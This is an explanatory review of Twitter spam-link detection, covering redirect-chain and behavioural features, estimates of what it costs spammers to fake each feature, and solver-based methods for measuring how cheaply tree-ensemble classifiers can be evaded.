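| Heterogeneity | Geographic distance | Total kilometres that the chain covers from server to server |
| | Continents | Different continents in the chain |
| | Countries | Different countries in the chain |
| | IP addresses | Different IP addresses in the chain |
| | Domains | Different domains in the chain |
| | Top-level domains | Different domain endings in the chain, such as .com |
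| Flexibility | Chain length | Addresses in the chain |
| | Distance to entry point | Steps from the initial URL to the entry point |
| | Initial URLs | Initial URLs in the component |
| | Initial domains | Domain names among the initial URLs |
| | Landing URLs | Final pages that the chain leads to |
| | IP addresses per URL | Average number of IP addresses for each address in the chain |
| | IP addresses per landing URL | Average number of IP addresses for each landing page in the component |
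| Post and account | Mentions | Other users that the post names with an @ sign |
| | Hashtags | Hashtags in the post |
| | Posts | Posts that the account has sent |
| | Link share | Percentage of the account's posts that contain a link |

The three invented chains, without cloaking, show how the less obvious graph features work. In the chain from A1, the four addresses have in-degrees of 0, 1, 3 and 1, for an average of 1.25. The redirects from A1 to A2 and from A2 to R each occur once in the data, and the one from R to L1 occurs twice, so the chain weight is 4. The component contains seven of the 8 × 7 = 56 possible redirects between its eight addresses, so its density is 7/56, or 0.125. The distance to the entry point is 2.

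The number of domains per landing server is high when a spammer puts, for example, fifty scam domains on one server. If the spammer instead copies one scam page to five servers, so that it stays online if one goes down, the number of IP addresses per landing URL is high.

Of the 25 features, 21 describe infrastructure and would work equally well for links in emails or on other social networks. The other four depend on Twitter and are based on simpler observations about spammers' habits, such as that they tend to post more links than ordinary users. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) pairs the share of an account's posts that contain links with its number of followers, because spammers find it hard to gain a large following.

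A graph can also be built from ordinary hyperlinks, which readers choose whether to click. In preliminary results, *SiNMULI* (2026) found that malicious sites were less central in such a graph than legitimate ones and had sparser neighbourhoods. In redirect graphs, by contrast, spam links are unusually well connected. A likely reason is that spammers create the redirects to their own pages, while most hyperlinks to a site come from other people, who have little reason to link to spam.

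### The dataset that later studies used

The data from Kwon and colleagues became a public test set of 186,526 distinct spam posts and 236,146 harmless ones. To label them, the researchers collected posts from suspended users, identified harmless users, and annotated posts and links by hand. The manual work matters because suspended users may also have posted harmless links, and active users may be spammers Twitter hasn't caught.

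Chen and colleagues rescaled each of the 25 features to run from 0 to 1, then randomly assigned 70% of the posts to training and 30% to testing. Their ordinary boosted model caught about 99.7% of the spam in the test set.

The difference in features explains at most part of the gap between WarningBird's 30% and the much better result from Chen and colleagues. Lee and Kim tested on data from a later month, with labels from suspensions alone, and fewer than 5% of their test links were spam. In the test by Chen and colleagues, 44% were spam, and a random split can put links from one campaign in both the training and the test data. All the links in a component share its size and density, so a model may do well partly by recognising campaigns from the training data.

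### How people post and click

Some features reflect the behaviour of many people, not just the spammer's. In *Detecting Spam URLs in Social Media via Behavioral Analysis*, Cao and Caverlee (2015) tried to detect spam links only from how users posted and clicked them, without examining the post's text or the landing page. They expected this behaviour to be harder for spammers to manipulate. In January 2013 they collected 13.7 million posts containing 7.29 million different links shortened by Bitly, which published click counts.

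They computed five posting features and ten click features for each link. Two of the posting features are the median numbers of followers and friends among the accounts that posted the link. The others are the number of posts, their spread over the month, and an intensity score:

intensity = posts / (s × d + 1)

Here d is the number of different days the link appeared, and s is the standard deviation of the posting dates, a measure of how spread out they are. If accounts post a link 31 times on one day, s is 0 and the intensity is 31. If they post it once a day throughout January, as they might with a daily weather forecast, s is about 8.9, d is 31, and the intensity is only about 0.11. Accounts posted the link with the highest intensity in the data nearly 30,000 times in a single day.

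The click features include the total number of clicks, clicks per post, the number of days with clicks, and the daily rises and falls in clicks. One feature counts the days between the peak in posts and the peak in clicks. A large gap suggests that people also found the link somewhere other than Twitter.

Cao and Caverlee trained random forests and measured their precision and recall. For spam, precision is the share of flagged links that are spam, and recall is the true positive rate. They computed both measures for spam and for harmless links and combined the results. On 338 links they had labelled by hand, precision and recall were both 0.86. Both were 0.83 with click features alone and 0.84 with posting features alone, so either kind of behaviour provided most of the information.

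On a larger set of 2,098 links, labeled using a public list of domains, precision and recall were only about 0.74. The list identified links to malware and phishing but confirmed only 21 links as harmless, so Cao and Caverlee filled the rest of the harmless half with 1,028 links of unknown status. Some of these may well have been spam, so wrong labels may partly explain the lower score. The score of 0.86 also has a weakness, since it is based on only 124 spam links.

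In the larger set, about 20% of the spam links came from accounts whose median number of friends was zero, and another 20% from accounts with a median above 1,000. Cao and Caverlee suggest that the first group were newly registered accounts and the second were established accounts taking part in paid campaigns. Harmless links mostly came from accounts with fewer than 300 friends and almost never from accounts with none. In the hand-labelled set, spam links got fewer clicks per post than harmless links, perhaps because fewer people found them interesting.

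These results show that people post and click spam links differently from other links, but they do not show that a platform could use this difference soon enough to protect users. The features summarise a month of activity, and every link had at least 100 clicks in the larger set or 30 posts in the hand-labelled set. Most clicks on a spam link come within a day, so a detector that waits for a month of clicks would flag the link after nearly all the victims had visited it. Redirect features are available as soon as a crawler has followed the link, although they also become more informative as more links join the component.

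### What a platform sees that outsiders cannot

Cao and Caverlee could study clicks only on Bitly links, because Bitly published its click data. Twitter can count clicks minute by minute on every link that passes through its own shortener, t.co. It also has the registration and login records of every account, which may connect accounts whose public profiles look unrelated.

Twitter also has every post, which greatly helps a method that depends on connections between links. Lee and Kim had a 1% sample, which took about an hour to yield 10,000 posts with links. They analysed only entry points that appeared more than once in a group of that size. Suppose a campaign sends 100 posts through one redirector within an hour. A 1% sample will contain one of them on average, and has only about a 26% chance of containing two or more. An outsider would usually miss this campaign, while Twitter would have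 all 100 links and could see that they pass through the same redirector.

Twitter can't observe where a browser goes after it leaves t.co. To learn the rest of the chain, it has to send a crawler, which spammers can mislead through cloaking. SpiderWeb, the system in *Shady Paths*, avoids this problem by collecting redirect chains from the browsers of many real users, who reach the pages that spammers want them to see. But some of those users reach a harmful page before the system has enough chains to judge it. In a test with 10,914 users, SpiderWeb detected the phishing sites only after they had compromised 723 users, according to *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research. It protected the remaining 93%.

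## Estimating what it costs spammers to change each feature

A feature protects a classifier from evasion only if changing it costs the spammer something. Building a robust detector therefore requires estimating each feature's manipulation cost, which is the money or effort a spammer spends, the reach they lose, or the risk of detection they take on to raise or lower it. Because spammers don't publish these costs, researchers infer them from the changes spammers already make, from prices on underground markets, and from how a spam campaign works.

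### What spammers already change

In *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013) looked for signs of evasion in real accounts. They collected 485,721 Twitter accounts with up to 40 recent posts each, for a total of about 14.4 million posts. To find malicious links, they used Google's blocklist and a virtual computer that opened each link in a real browser and recorded any tampering with the computer's files. In 2,933 accounts, more than 10% of the collected posts were malicious. They checked these accounts by hand and confirmed 2,060 as spammers.

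They then rebuilt four earlier detectors of spam accounts and ran them on this data. The best one missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst about 40%. The missed spammers had more followers and more posts than other spammers, which made them look more like ordinary users. A detector that uses follower counts will miss any spammer who happens to have a normal count, so this doesn't prove that the missed spammers were trying to evade detection.

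The trade in followers is better evidence. Yang and colleagues found eight websites that sold followers for $5 to $49 per thousand. They also found accounts that seemed to be disguising their posts. One put famous quotations between its phishing links, which lowered the share of its posts that contained a link. Another promoted the same trap in three wordings. Public software could already reword a message in hundreds of ways.

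### A formula for robustness

To compare features, Yang and colleagues defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is the cost of getting past the feature and P(F) is the profit from the spam that the account can then send. Take the ratio of friends (the accounts a user follows) to followers, which is often high for spammers because they follow many strangers who don't follow them back. If the classifier tolerates a ratio of at most T, the cost is

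C = (friends / T) × price of one follower

With 2,000 friends and a T of 1, the spammer needs 2,000 followers, which would have cost between $10 and $98 at the prices above. Similarly, if the classifier allows links in up to 10% of posts, a spammer who wants to send 100 spam links has to send 1,000 posts in total. Software can write and send the other 900 for almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues had no figures for P(F), so they ranked the features by robustness instead of estimating dollar amounts. They gave low ratings to most features of an account's profile and posts, including the number of followers, the share of posts with hashtags and the similarity of the posts. The four features with the highest rating were the age of the account, which a spammer can't edit, and three that depend on the network of followers.

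The clustering coefficient measures how well an account's neighbours in that network know each other. If an account has K neighbours with e connections among them, the coefficient is

2e / (K(K − 1))

If an ordinary user has five neighbours and six of the ten possible connections between them exist, the user's clustering coefficient is 0.6. If a spammer follows five strangers and only two of them are connected to each other, the spammer's coefficient is 0.1. Betweenness centrality measures how often the shortest path between two other accounts runs through a given account. It tends to be high for spammers because following unrelated strangers creates shortcuts between them. A spammer could make both numbers look normal by following people who know each other, but finding such people takes time, and following only them leaves fewer potential victims.

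The last of the four features divides an account's number of friends by those friends' median number of followers. Ordinary users with few friends get a low value, and so do celebrities, who mostly follow other popular accounts. Spammers get a high value. A spammer can raise the average popularity of their friends by following a few celebrities, but to raise the median, about half of the accounts they follow would have to be popular.

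The middle of the ranking is less reliable than the ends. The paper's text has 24 features, with 16 rated low, 4 medium and 4 high, while its table has 25, with 15 low, 6 medium and 4 high. The table also rates the friend-to-follower ratio as medium, although according to the text a spammer can get past it for little money.

Yang and colleagues designed ten new features, three of which describe the follower graph. A random forest with eight older features caught 73.7% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the other accounts. With the ten new features added, it caught 84.8% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. The graph features probably weren't the main reason for the improvement. When the researchers used three measures to rank 18 features by how well each separated spammers from other users, betweenness centrality, a graph feature, came 3rd, 18th and 17th. The share of posts that an account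 sent through Twitter's programming interface, which many automated accounts use, came 1st, 1st and 3rd, but Yang and colleagues rated its robustness only as medium. The improvement shows that the new features were useful, but it doesn't show that they were hard to fake, because the spammers in the test had no reason to evade features that didn't exist yet.

### What accounts and servers sell for

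Market prices give a firmer basis for some of these ratings. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* analysed 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. The average price was $1,598 for accounts with names of at most four characters, $298 for accounts with longer names, and $148 when the seller didn't give the length. Prices also rose with the number of followers. The researchers concluded that a very short name is expensive to get, while a spammer can choose any length of five or more characters at no real cost.

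These are asking prices for accounts that buyers want for their name or their audience, and most spammers need neither. The $1,300 difference also can't be attributed to the short name alone, because accounts with short names may also be older or have more followers. Kireev and colleagues have the same problem when they derive the cost of each feature from the prices of whole accounts.

Spammers who need many accounts buy them in bulk from merchants. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues tracked 27 of these merchants and bought accounts from them with Twitter's permission. They bought 121,027 accounts, according to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's federal police. During the months they were active, the merchants apparently registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, so their prices reflect what many spammers paid.

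More recent figures come from several kinds of seller. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index, covering more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, of what it costs to pass the text-message check that most platforms require for a new account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the index's average price for X. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) compared the prices of ready-made fake accounts in late 2025 as part of a yearly test for a NATO-accredited research centre. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) surveyed websites that sell accounts to the public, and The Record reported prices that the security company CloudSEK had found on underground markets.

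| Date | Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | New account, bought in bulk | about $0.04 | RCMP |
| Around January 2024 | Account more than five years old | $1.50 | The Record |
| Around January 2024 | Account with a blue badge | $35 | The Record |
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Phone check for one X account | $0.10 | University of Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | Fake X account | €0.013 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
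| August 2026 | New X account from a website | $9 | DomainTools |
| August 2026 | Old X account from the same website | $20 | DomainTools |

The range is very wide, partly because the quality of the numbers varies. Cambridge researchers who tried to register fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms have learned to reject many cheap virtual numbers, but they can hardly distinguish numbers on real SIM cards from those of ordinary customers. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that X was "quite lax" compared with other platforms.

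A cheap account may also not last. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial providers and identified the accounts that delivered them. After five weeks, X had removed 82% of these accounts. If accounts that cost 1.3 cents disappeared at that rate, each surviving account would have cost about 7 cents, which is still very little. A spammer whose links get most of their clicks within a day also doesn't need an account for five weeks.

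These prices contradict one of the highest ratings from Yang and colleagues, who considered account age hard to fake because established accounts were expensive. They cited a bid of $1,550 for an account with more than 1,390 followers, but that price was mostly for the followers. An account that was merely old cost $1.50 around 2024, and on the website that DomainTools found, age added $11 to the price. Sellers register accounts and leave them unused for months, or hijack old ones. Both methods leave traces, such as a long silence followed by a burst of posts or a login from a new country, but a feature that measures only age misses them.

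Followers, by contrast, have become more expensive to fake. In late 2025, a standard package of fake likes, comments, views and followers cost more on X than on six other platforms. Bought followers may also disappear. If X removes them as fast as it removed the other accounts in the test, only about 180 out of 1,000 will remain after five weeks. The low rating that Yang and colleagues gave to follower counts may therefore be out of date too.

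There is much less evidence about what servers cost spammers. DomainTools found a website selling accounts with Amazon's cloud service for $30, $45 and $70, probably depending on how much computing capacity each account could use. Such an account gives a spammer servers under someone else's name, but it can't replace bulletproof hosting because Amazon can close it after a complaint.

### Why a change costs something

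Market prices reflect only some of what deters a spammer from changing a feature. Chen and colleagues list five factors to consider when rating a feature, of which money is the most obvious. Another is whether the change would remove something the attack needs. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on visitors' computers can't drop the mining calculation to avoid detection, because it would stop earning. A third is whether the change would raise suspicion, as when an account posts so much to alter one number that it attracts attention for another reason.

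The fourth factor is the direction of the change, and the fifth is the starting point. A spammer who hijacks an ordinary person's account starts with years of harmless posts and real friends, so they have to change far less than a spammer who starts with an empty account.

According to Chen and colleagues, all five factors affect the spammer's return on investment. Some increase the investment, for example by requiring extra servers. Others reduce the revenue, because fewer people see the link or because Twitter suspends some of the accounts. Their shared effect on return allows a rough comparison between a server and a hashtag.

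Chen and colleagues used these factors to rate their 25 Twitter features as negligible, low, medium or high in cost, separately for each direction. The ratings are relative and don't stand for amounts in dollars. Fifteen of the features show the pattern:

| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-point in-degree | Medium | Negligible |
| Component size | Low | Negligible |
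| Domains per server | Medium | Negligible |
| Domains per landing server | High | Negligible |
| Geographic distance | High | Negligible |
| Countries | Medium | Negligible |
| IP addresses | Low | Negligible |
| Domains | Low | Negligible |
| Chain length | Low | Negligible |
| Initial URLs | Low | Negligible |
| IP addresses per landing URL | Low | High |
| Mentions | Negligible | Low |
| Hashtags | Negligible | Low |
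| Posts | Negligible | Medium |
| Link share | Negligible | Low |

Most of the infrastructure features have high values for spam, so a spammer would usually want to lower them. Chen and colleagues rate 2 of the 21 features as high in cost to lower, 5 as medium and 14 as low. Researchers chose these features because they are hard to manipulate, but two-thirds cost fairly little to change in the direction that helps the spammer most. The cost of raising a feature also matters, because a tree ensemble may contain thresholds above which a higher value happens to look harmless.

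The ratings are expert judgements, and another expert could reasonably move many of them by a step. For example, Chen and colleagues say in explaining their method that raising the number of IP addresses should count as a medium cost, because it means renting servers, but they rate the same change as negligible for Twitter. One possible reason is that a spammer can lengthen a redirect chain with free services that run on other people's servers.

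### What the spammer would have to do

The number of posts is the most expensive of the four post and account features to raise. Mentions and hashtags were limited by the 140 characters a post could hold when the data was collected, and the share of posts with links can't exceed 100%. The number of posts has no such limit, so an account that posts constantly ends up far above almost everyone else. A simple filter can then catch it, and the main cost to the spammer is losing the account. A spammer who wants a lower number can post less from each account and spread the links over more accounts, which are cheap.

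Changing this feature also changes others. The spammer who sent 900 harmless posts to hide 100 links cut the share of posts with links to 10%, but also raised the total number of posts by 900. Chen and colleagues rate the cost of the first change as negligible and the cost of the second as medium. The rating for a single feature can therefore understate the cost of a disguise.

To lower the entry point's in-degree, a spammer has to link fewer addresses to each redirector. If 300 addresses lead directly to one redirector and the classifier would accept 30, the spammer could spread the traffic over ten redirectors and pay for nine more servers, or give up 90% of the addresses and most of the visitors they bring. Putting ten redirect domains on the existing server would avoid the extra rent, but it would raise the number of domains per server, which the classifier also measures. The medium rating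 seems reasonable, since redirectors hold no harmful content and can run on ordinary servers. Raising the in-degree only requires more links to the same redirector.

Geographic distance is harder to control. To imitate the short distances of harmless chains, a spammer would have to pay more for machines that are close together instead of using cheap ones in distant countries. Chen and colleagues therefore rate the cost of reducing this distance as high.

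But the high rating holds only if the spammer needs the most distant server in the chain. Suppose a chain runs from New York to Frankfurt, on to Singapore and back to a landing page in Frankfurt, about 26,800 kilometres in all. Removing the Singapore server cuts the distance to 6,200 kilometres. Chen and colleagues rate shortening a chain as low in cost, because the spammer loses only some flexibility.

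Servers for landing pages are expensive because these pages contain the scam itself. Ordinary hosting companies remove them after complaints, so spammers usually put them on bulletproof hosting. A spammer who keeps fifty scam domains on one such server and wants only five per server needs nine more servers. Closing 45 of the domains would avoid that expense but reduce the spammer's income. The spammer could also spread the domains across cheap servers, but their owners would take the pages offline more often and interrupt the campaign.

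The number of IP addresses per landing URL is the only infrastructure feature that is expensive to raise, since each additional address requires another server with a copy of the page. This high cost rating overstates how well the feature protects the classifier, because many copies of one page are a sign of spam. A spammer who wanted to look harmless would normally reduce the number of copies, which Chen and colleagues rate as low in cost.

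### Do spammers control their redirect chains?

Yizheng Chen is the first author of both the study behind these ratings and *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, but the two papers rate redirects differently. The paper on global robustness has only two categories. A feature is low-cost if a spammer can set it to almost any value with trivial effort, and high-cost otherwise. The paper classifies the four post and account features as low-cost and all 21 features of the redirect chains and their servers as high-cost.

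Some of the disagreement comes from wording. A change that takes a little money or effort has a "low" cost on the four-step scale, but makes the feature "high-cost" on the two-step scale because it isn't trivial. Chain length can fit both descriptions. But wording can't explain the ratings for raising a feature's value. On the four-step scale, 20 of the 21 redirect features have a negligible cost to raise, which is close to the other paper's definition of a low-cost feature. The papers also differ on the number of posts, which one treats as trivial to change and the other as moderately expensive to raise.

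The paper on global robustness bases its view on how criminals trade web traffic. Some criminals collect visitors and sell them to others, who may resell them, and redirects send the visitors from seller to buyer. A spammer in this market doesn't own most of the redirect chain, so they can't move someone else's redirector to another country or stop other customers from using it.

This argument works well for features of the whole connected component, such as its size or its number of initial URLs, because these depend on links that other people post. It also works for landing servers when the person posting the links is only a paid marketer, as was probably the case in the 2017 botnet. Such a marketer can't decide how many servers the dating site uses.

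The argument is weaker for a single chain. A spammer who doesn't own a redirector can still stop using it, buy from a different trader or send visitors straight to the landing page. Market trading also doesn't make most features hard to increase. Anyone can increase a shared redirector's in-degree and the size of the component by posting another hundred links through it, without asking the owner.

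Neither set of ratings fits every spammer. Someone who runs the whole operation can change most of the chain but has to pay for it, while someone who rents parts of it can change less but can abandon those parts more easily. For a detector that has to withstand both, it is safer to treat chain length and the numbers of domains and IP addresses as fairly cheap to lower, as Chen and colleagues do, and to rely more on landing servers and on features that depend on many people's links. This may reduce accuracy somewhat. Data on who owned the redirectors in these chains would settle much of the disagreement.

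### Generated text and paid badges

Chen and her co-authors made their ratings before language models could write convincing posts for almost nothing. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which a language model wrote posts, other AI tools made pictures and videos, and ordinary automation software published them from fake accounts. After setup, it ran without human help on all seven platforms they tested. They estimated that €10 would buy hundreds of videos or thousands of images.

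For features that measure wording, language models improve the disguise more than they lower its cost. Rewording already cost little when Yang and colleagues studied it, and they rated text similarity and the use of typical spam words as easy to evade. But the software of that time produced clumsy variations, and some spammers filled their accounts with quotations or meaningless words that a human moderator would notice. A language model can write a believable history for each account. Lowering the share of posts with links always cost almost nothing, and now it is also less risky.

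Spammers may now lose less reach by giving up hashtags than they used to. The security company Cyabra, which contributed an analysis to the same report, compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with those from 2024–2025. The newer ones used fewer hashtags and more often replied to posts by journalists, influencers and other popular accounts, which already had an audience. A model can find suitable posts and write replies that match their topic and tone. Cyabra studied mostly political campaigns, so it isn't certain how many link spammers have adopted this method, but it isn't specific to politics.

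The cost of posting more has probably changed less. A language model makes each post cheaper to write, but the main cost was the suspicion that very active accounts attract. Cyabra's newer accounts posted little and steadily, which suggests their operators still considered high volume risky.

Features that detect automation are more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues rated the share of posts sent through the programming interface medium because spammers would otherwise need people to post by hand on the website, which takes far more work. Software that operates a browser or phone the way a person does would remove most of that work. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mention, but didn't try, using AI-controlled phones to register accounts on the Russian network VKontakte, which accepts registrations only through its app.

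Text generation doesn't provide servers, IP addresses or phone numbers. A campaign with perfect posts still needs somewhere to host its landing pages, so the high ratings for landing servers and geographic distance should hold. The lower ratings for infrastructure are less certain because they partly reflect the effort of setting up and maintaining many domains and redirectors. AI tools that write and run code could take over some of this work, though spammers would still pay the same rent.

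Paid verification has had a more abrupt effect, because it lets spammers buy a blue badge that had been almost impossible for them to fake. Until April 2023, about 300,000 users, many of them journalists, athletes and public figures, had a badge that Twitter had given them for free. Fortune (2023) reported that the company then began removing it from accounts that didn't pay, with prices starting at $8 a month for individuals. Dark Reading notes that anyone could now buy the badge without validation.

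The badge may still persuade people. *Account Verification on Social Media*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, reports a survey of 299 Americans in which more than half misunderstood what an account needed to get one. X does check organisations for the gold badge, and this check adds to the price of an account. Around January 2024, most stolen accounts with a gold badge sold for about $500, compared with $35 for an account with a blue one. TechRadar's *Fake and Stolen X Gold accounts for sale on the Dark Web* describes a gold-badge account with 28,000 followers offered for $2,000 to $2,500.

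The blue badge is expensive for bulk spam. At the 2023 price, badges for 1,000 accounts would cost $8,000 a month, while the accounts themselves cost about €13 in late 2025. A spammer might buy badges for a few accounts that have to look trustworthy, but is unlikely to buy them for thousands of accounts that X will soon remove. A missing badge is little evidence of spam, since most ordinary users never had one. A classifier can treat a blue badge as weak evidence that an account isn't disposable, but no longer as evidence of who owns it.

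## Measuring how cheaply a trained classifier can be evaded

The ordinary boosted model that Chen and colleagues trained on Twitter links was 99.38% accurate, but accuracy doesn't measure how much a spammer would have to change a link to evade the model. To measure that, they searched for the smallest change that would reverse the model's classification of a link, counting some changes for more than their actual size and none for less. On features scaled from 0 to 1, this weighted change averaged only 0.010, so the actual changes added up to at most about 1% of one feature's range on average.

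Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to evade. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained five neural networks on a public set of 11,430 legitimate and phishing URLs. Without an attack, their accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 94.4%. Under attack, the best network classified 58.0% of the phishing URLs correctly, and the worst only 8.9%.

### Finding the cheapest change with a solver

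Chen and colleagues used an attack on tree ensembles that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had presented in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). It looks for the altered row x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to C(x′) ≠ C(x)

where x is the original row, C is the classifier's verdict and d is the distance or cost of the change.

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the inputs moves the score fastest. This doesn't work on a tree ensemble, because its score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. An attacker therefore only has to decide which side of each threshold every feature should be on. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote this choice as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

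In an invented example, an ensemble adds the outputs of two trees and flags a link if the total is above 0. The first tree returns −2 if the link's redirect chain has fewer than four addresses. For longer chains, it returns −0.5 if the post has fewer than three hashtags and +1.5 otherwise. The second tree returns −1 if the chain has fewer than three addresses and +1 otherwise. A link with five addresses in its chain and four hashtags in its post scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the ensemble flags it.

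Each threshold becomes a variable that is 1 if the altered link is below the threshold and 0 if it isn't. Call these variables p₃ (fewer than three addresses), p₄ (fewer than four addresses) and h (fewer than three hashtags). Any chain with fewer than three addresses also has fewer than four, which gives the rule

p₃ ≤ p₄

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the link ends up there. The first tree has the leaves a₁, a₂ and a₃, in the order described above, and the second has b₁ and b₂. A link reaches exactly one leaf in each tree:

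a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1

Further rules tie the leaves to the thresholds, so that the variables can't describe a path that the trees don't contain:

a₁ = p₄, a₂ ≤ h ≤ 1 − a₃ and b₁ = p₃

The altered link must also get a harmless verdict:

−2a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 1.5a₃ − b₁ + b₂ ≤ 0

Finally, the program needs a cost to minimise. Suppose that removing an address from the chain costs 3 and removing a hashtag costs 1. Getting below four addresses means removing two, for a cost of 6, and getting below three means removing one more. Getting below three hashtags means removing two. The total cost is

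6p₄ + 3p₃ + 2h

With three thresholds, it is easy to list every consistent choice:

| Addresses | Hashtags | Cost | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | Spam |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Spam |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −1 | Harmless |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | −1 | Harmless |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | −3 | Harmless |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | −3 | Harmless |

Shortening the chain to three addresses evades the classifier at the lowest cost, 6. Removing two hashtags would be enough to evade the first tree on its own, but the second tree keeps the total above 0. Without the rule p₃ ≤ p₄, the solver would return a cost of 5 for an impossible link whose chain has fewer than three addresses but not fewer than four.

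A real model has too many combinations to list. The ordinary Twitter model has 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, so it may contain up to 7,650 comparisons. The solver divides the problem into branches, for example by fixing p₄ at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It then calculates a lower bound on the cost of any solution in each branch. If it has already found a solution with a cost below that bound, it discards the branch.

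If the solver finishes, it has either found the smallest permitted change that alters the verdict or proved that none exists. Faster attacks that rely on rules of thumb can't prove this, so when one fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have missed a change that works.

Kantchelian and colleagues used their attack to compare several kinds of classifier on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. A random forest and a boosted ensemble misclassified 0.20% and 0.25% of the test images, while two linear models misclassified 1.5%. Yet on 100 images that every classifier had recognised correctly, the tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures. The researchers used only approximate attacks on a neural network and a support vector machine, which may have made those two look harder to evade than they are. The attack on the linear models was exact, so approximation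 can't explain why the more accurate tree ensembles were easier to evade than the linear models.

### Why the solver is too slow for training

The solver is too slow to generate examples for retraining the classifier. This defence would involve finding the cheapest evasion of every training link, adding the disguised links to the training data with the label "spam", and training again. Chen and colleagues report that the solver can take up to an hour to produce one example, depending on the size of the model. At an hour each, one pass through the 130,794 spam posts in their training set would take about 15 years on one machine. Boosting also changes the model with every new tree, so the examples would soon be out of date.

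Better software may help, but Kantchelian and colleagues proved that evading a tree ensemble is hard in general. They started from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. They turned each condition into a small tree that returns 1 if the assignment satisfies it and minus the number of conditions if not. The sum of the trees is positive only if every condition holds, so finding an input with a positive score solves the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for evading every possible tree ensemble would therefore solve every case of 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does that.

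Many ordinary ensembles are much easier to solve than this worst case, but a model trained to resist evasion can be very hard. When Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted model, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer.

They also built a faster attack. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the wrong classification, and it stops when the classification flips. Each step visits each comparison in the ensemble at most once. The attack doesn't guarantee the smallest change, but it was fast enough to generate more than 11 million altered images during training.

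### Giving each change a price

For Twitter links, Chen and colleagues replaced the distance in the solver's objective with the total cost c(x, x′), which has separate unit costs for raising and lowering each feature. This barely complicates the program, because it only changes the coefficients of the threshold variables, such as the 6 in the example above. They based the unit costs on their rating of each feature's cost as negligible, low, medium or high. In their main version, the unit costs for the lower three ratings are 1, 2 and 4. A high rating makes the cost infinite, which forbids the change.

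Suppose a spammer can get a link through in any of three ways, and that in the data the most hashtags in a post is 50, the longest chain has 50 addresses and the highest entry-point in-degree is 10,000:

| Change | Scaled change | Price per unit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove three hashtags | 0.06 | 1 (negligible) | 0.06 |
| Remove one address from the chain | 0.02 | 2 (low) | 0.04 |
| Have 200 fewer addresses redirect to the entry point | 0.02 | 4 (medium) | 0.08 |

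The attacker shortens the chain. Under an unweighted measure, this change would count the same as rerouting 200 addresses, because both have a size of 0.02.

Chen and colleagues tried four sets of prices, and they also ran the attack with every price equal to 1. The ordinary model did badly in all five tests:

| Negligible | Low | Medium | High | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
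| 1 | 2 | 4 | ∞ | 0.010 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ∞ | 0.009 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | 0.008 |

Small differences between these averages probably mean little. Raising the cost assigned to low-cost changes from 1 to 2 can't reduce the minimum cost of evasion for any link, yet the average falls from 0.009 to 0.008. Rounding doesn't explain this, because the same increase lowers another model's average from 0.062 to 0.054. One possible explanation is that the averages come from different samples of links.

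### What a cost of 0.010 leaves out

These costs are relative weights, not dollar amounts. Their ratio of 1 to 2 to 4 comes from the limits that Chen and colleagues set for the attacker during training. They allowed a low-cost feature to move twice as far as a medium-cost one, so each unit of change in it counts half as much. The results can be used to rank classifiers that share the same features, scaling and weights, but not to predict a spammer's expenses. If the evasion cost rose from 0.01 to 0.10, a spammer who only had to edit text might pay almost nothing extra, while one who had to rent a server might pay more than ten times as much.

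Dividing each feature by its maximum can also make large changes look tiny. Suppose the most active account in the data has sent two million posts. An account that sends 5,000 extra posts then raises its scaled post count by only 0.0025, which comes to 0.010 after multiplying by a weight of 4. Sending those posts would take 50 days at 100 posts a day.

For features with a small range, the error can go the other way. If the maximum is 50 hashtags and a tree has a threshold at 2.5, the solver can lower a post's count from three to just under 2.5, a change of about 0.01. Hashtag counts are whole numbers, so the spammer would have to go down to two, a change of 0.02. A tester can avoid this error by requiring the solver to use whole numbers.

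The solver may also return a row of feature values that no real link could have. Kantchelian and colleagues note that their program can include rules about how features depend on each other. Adding such rules can only raise the measured difficulty of evasion or leave it unchanged, so a test without them tends to make evasion look easier than it is.

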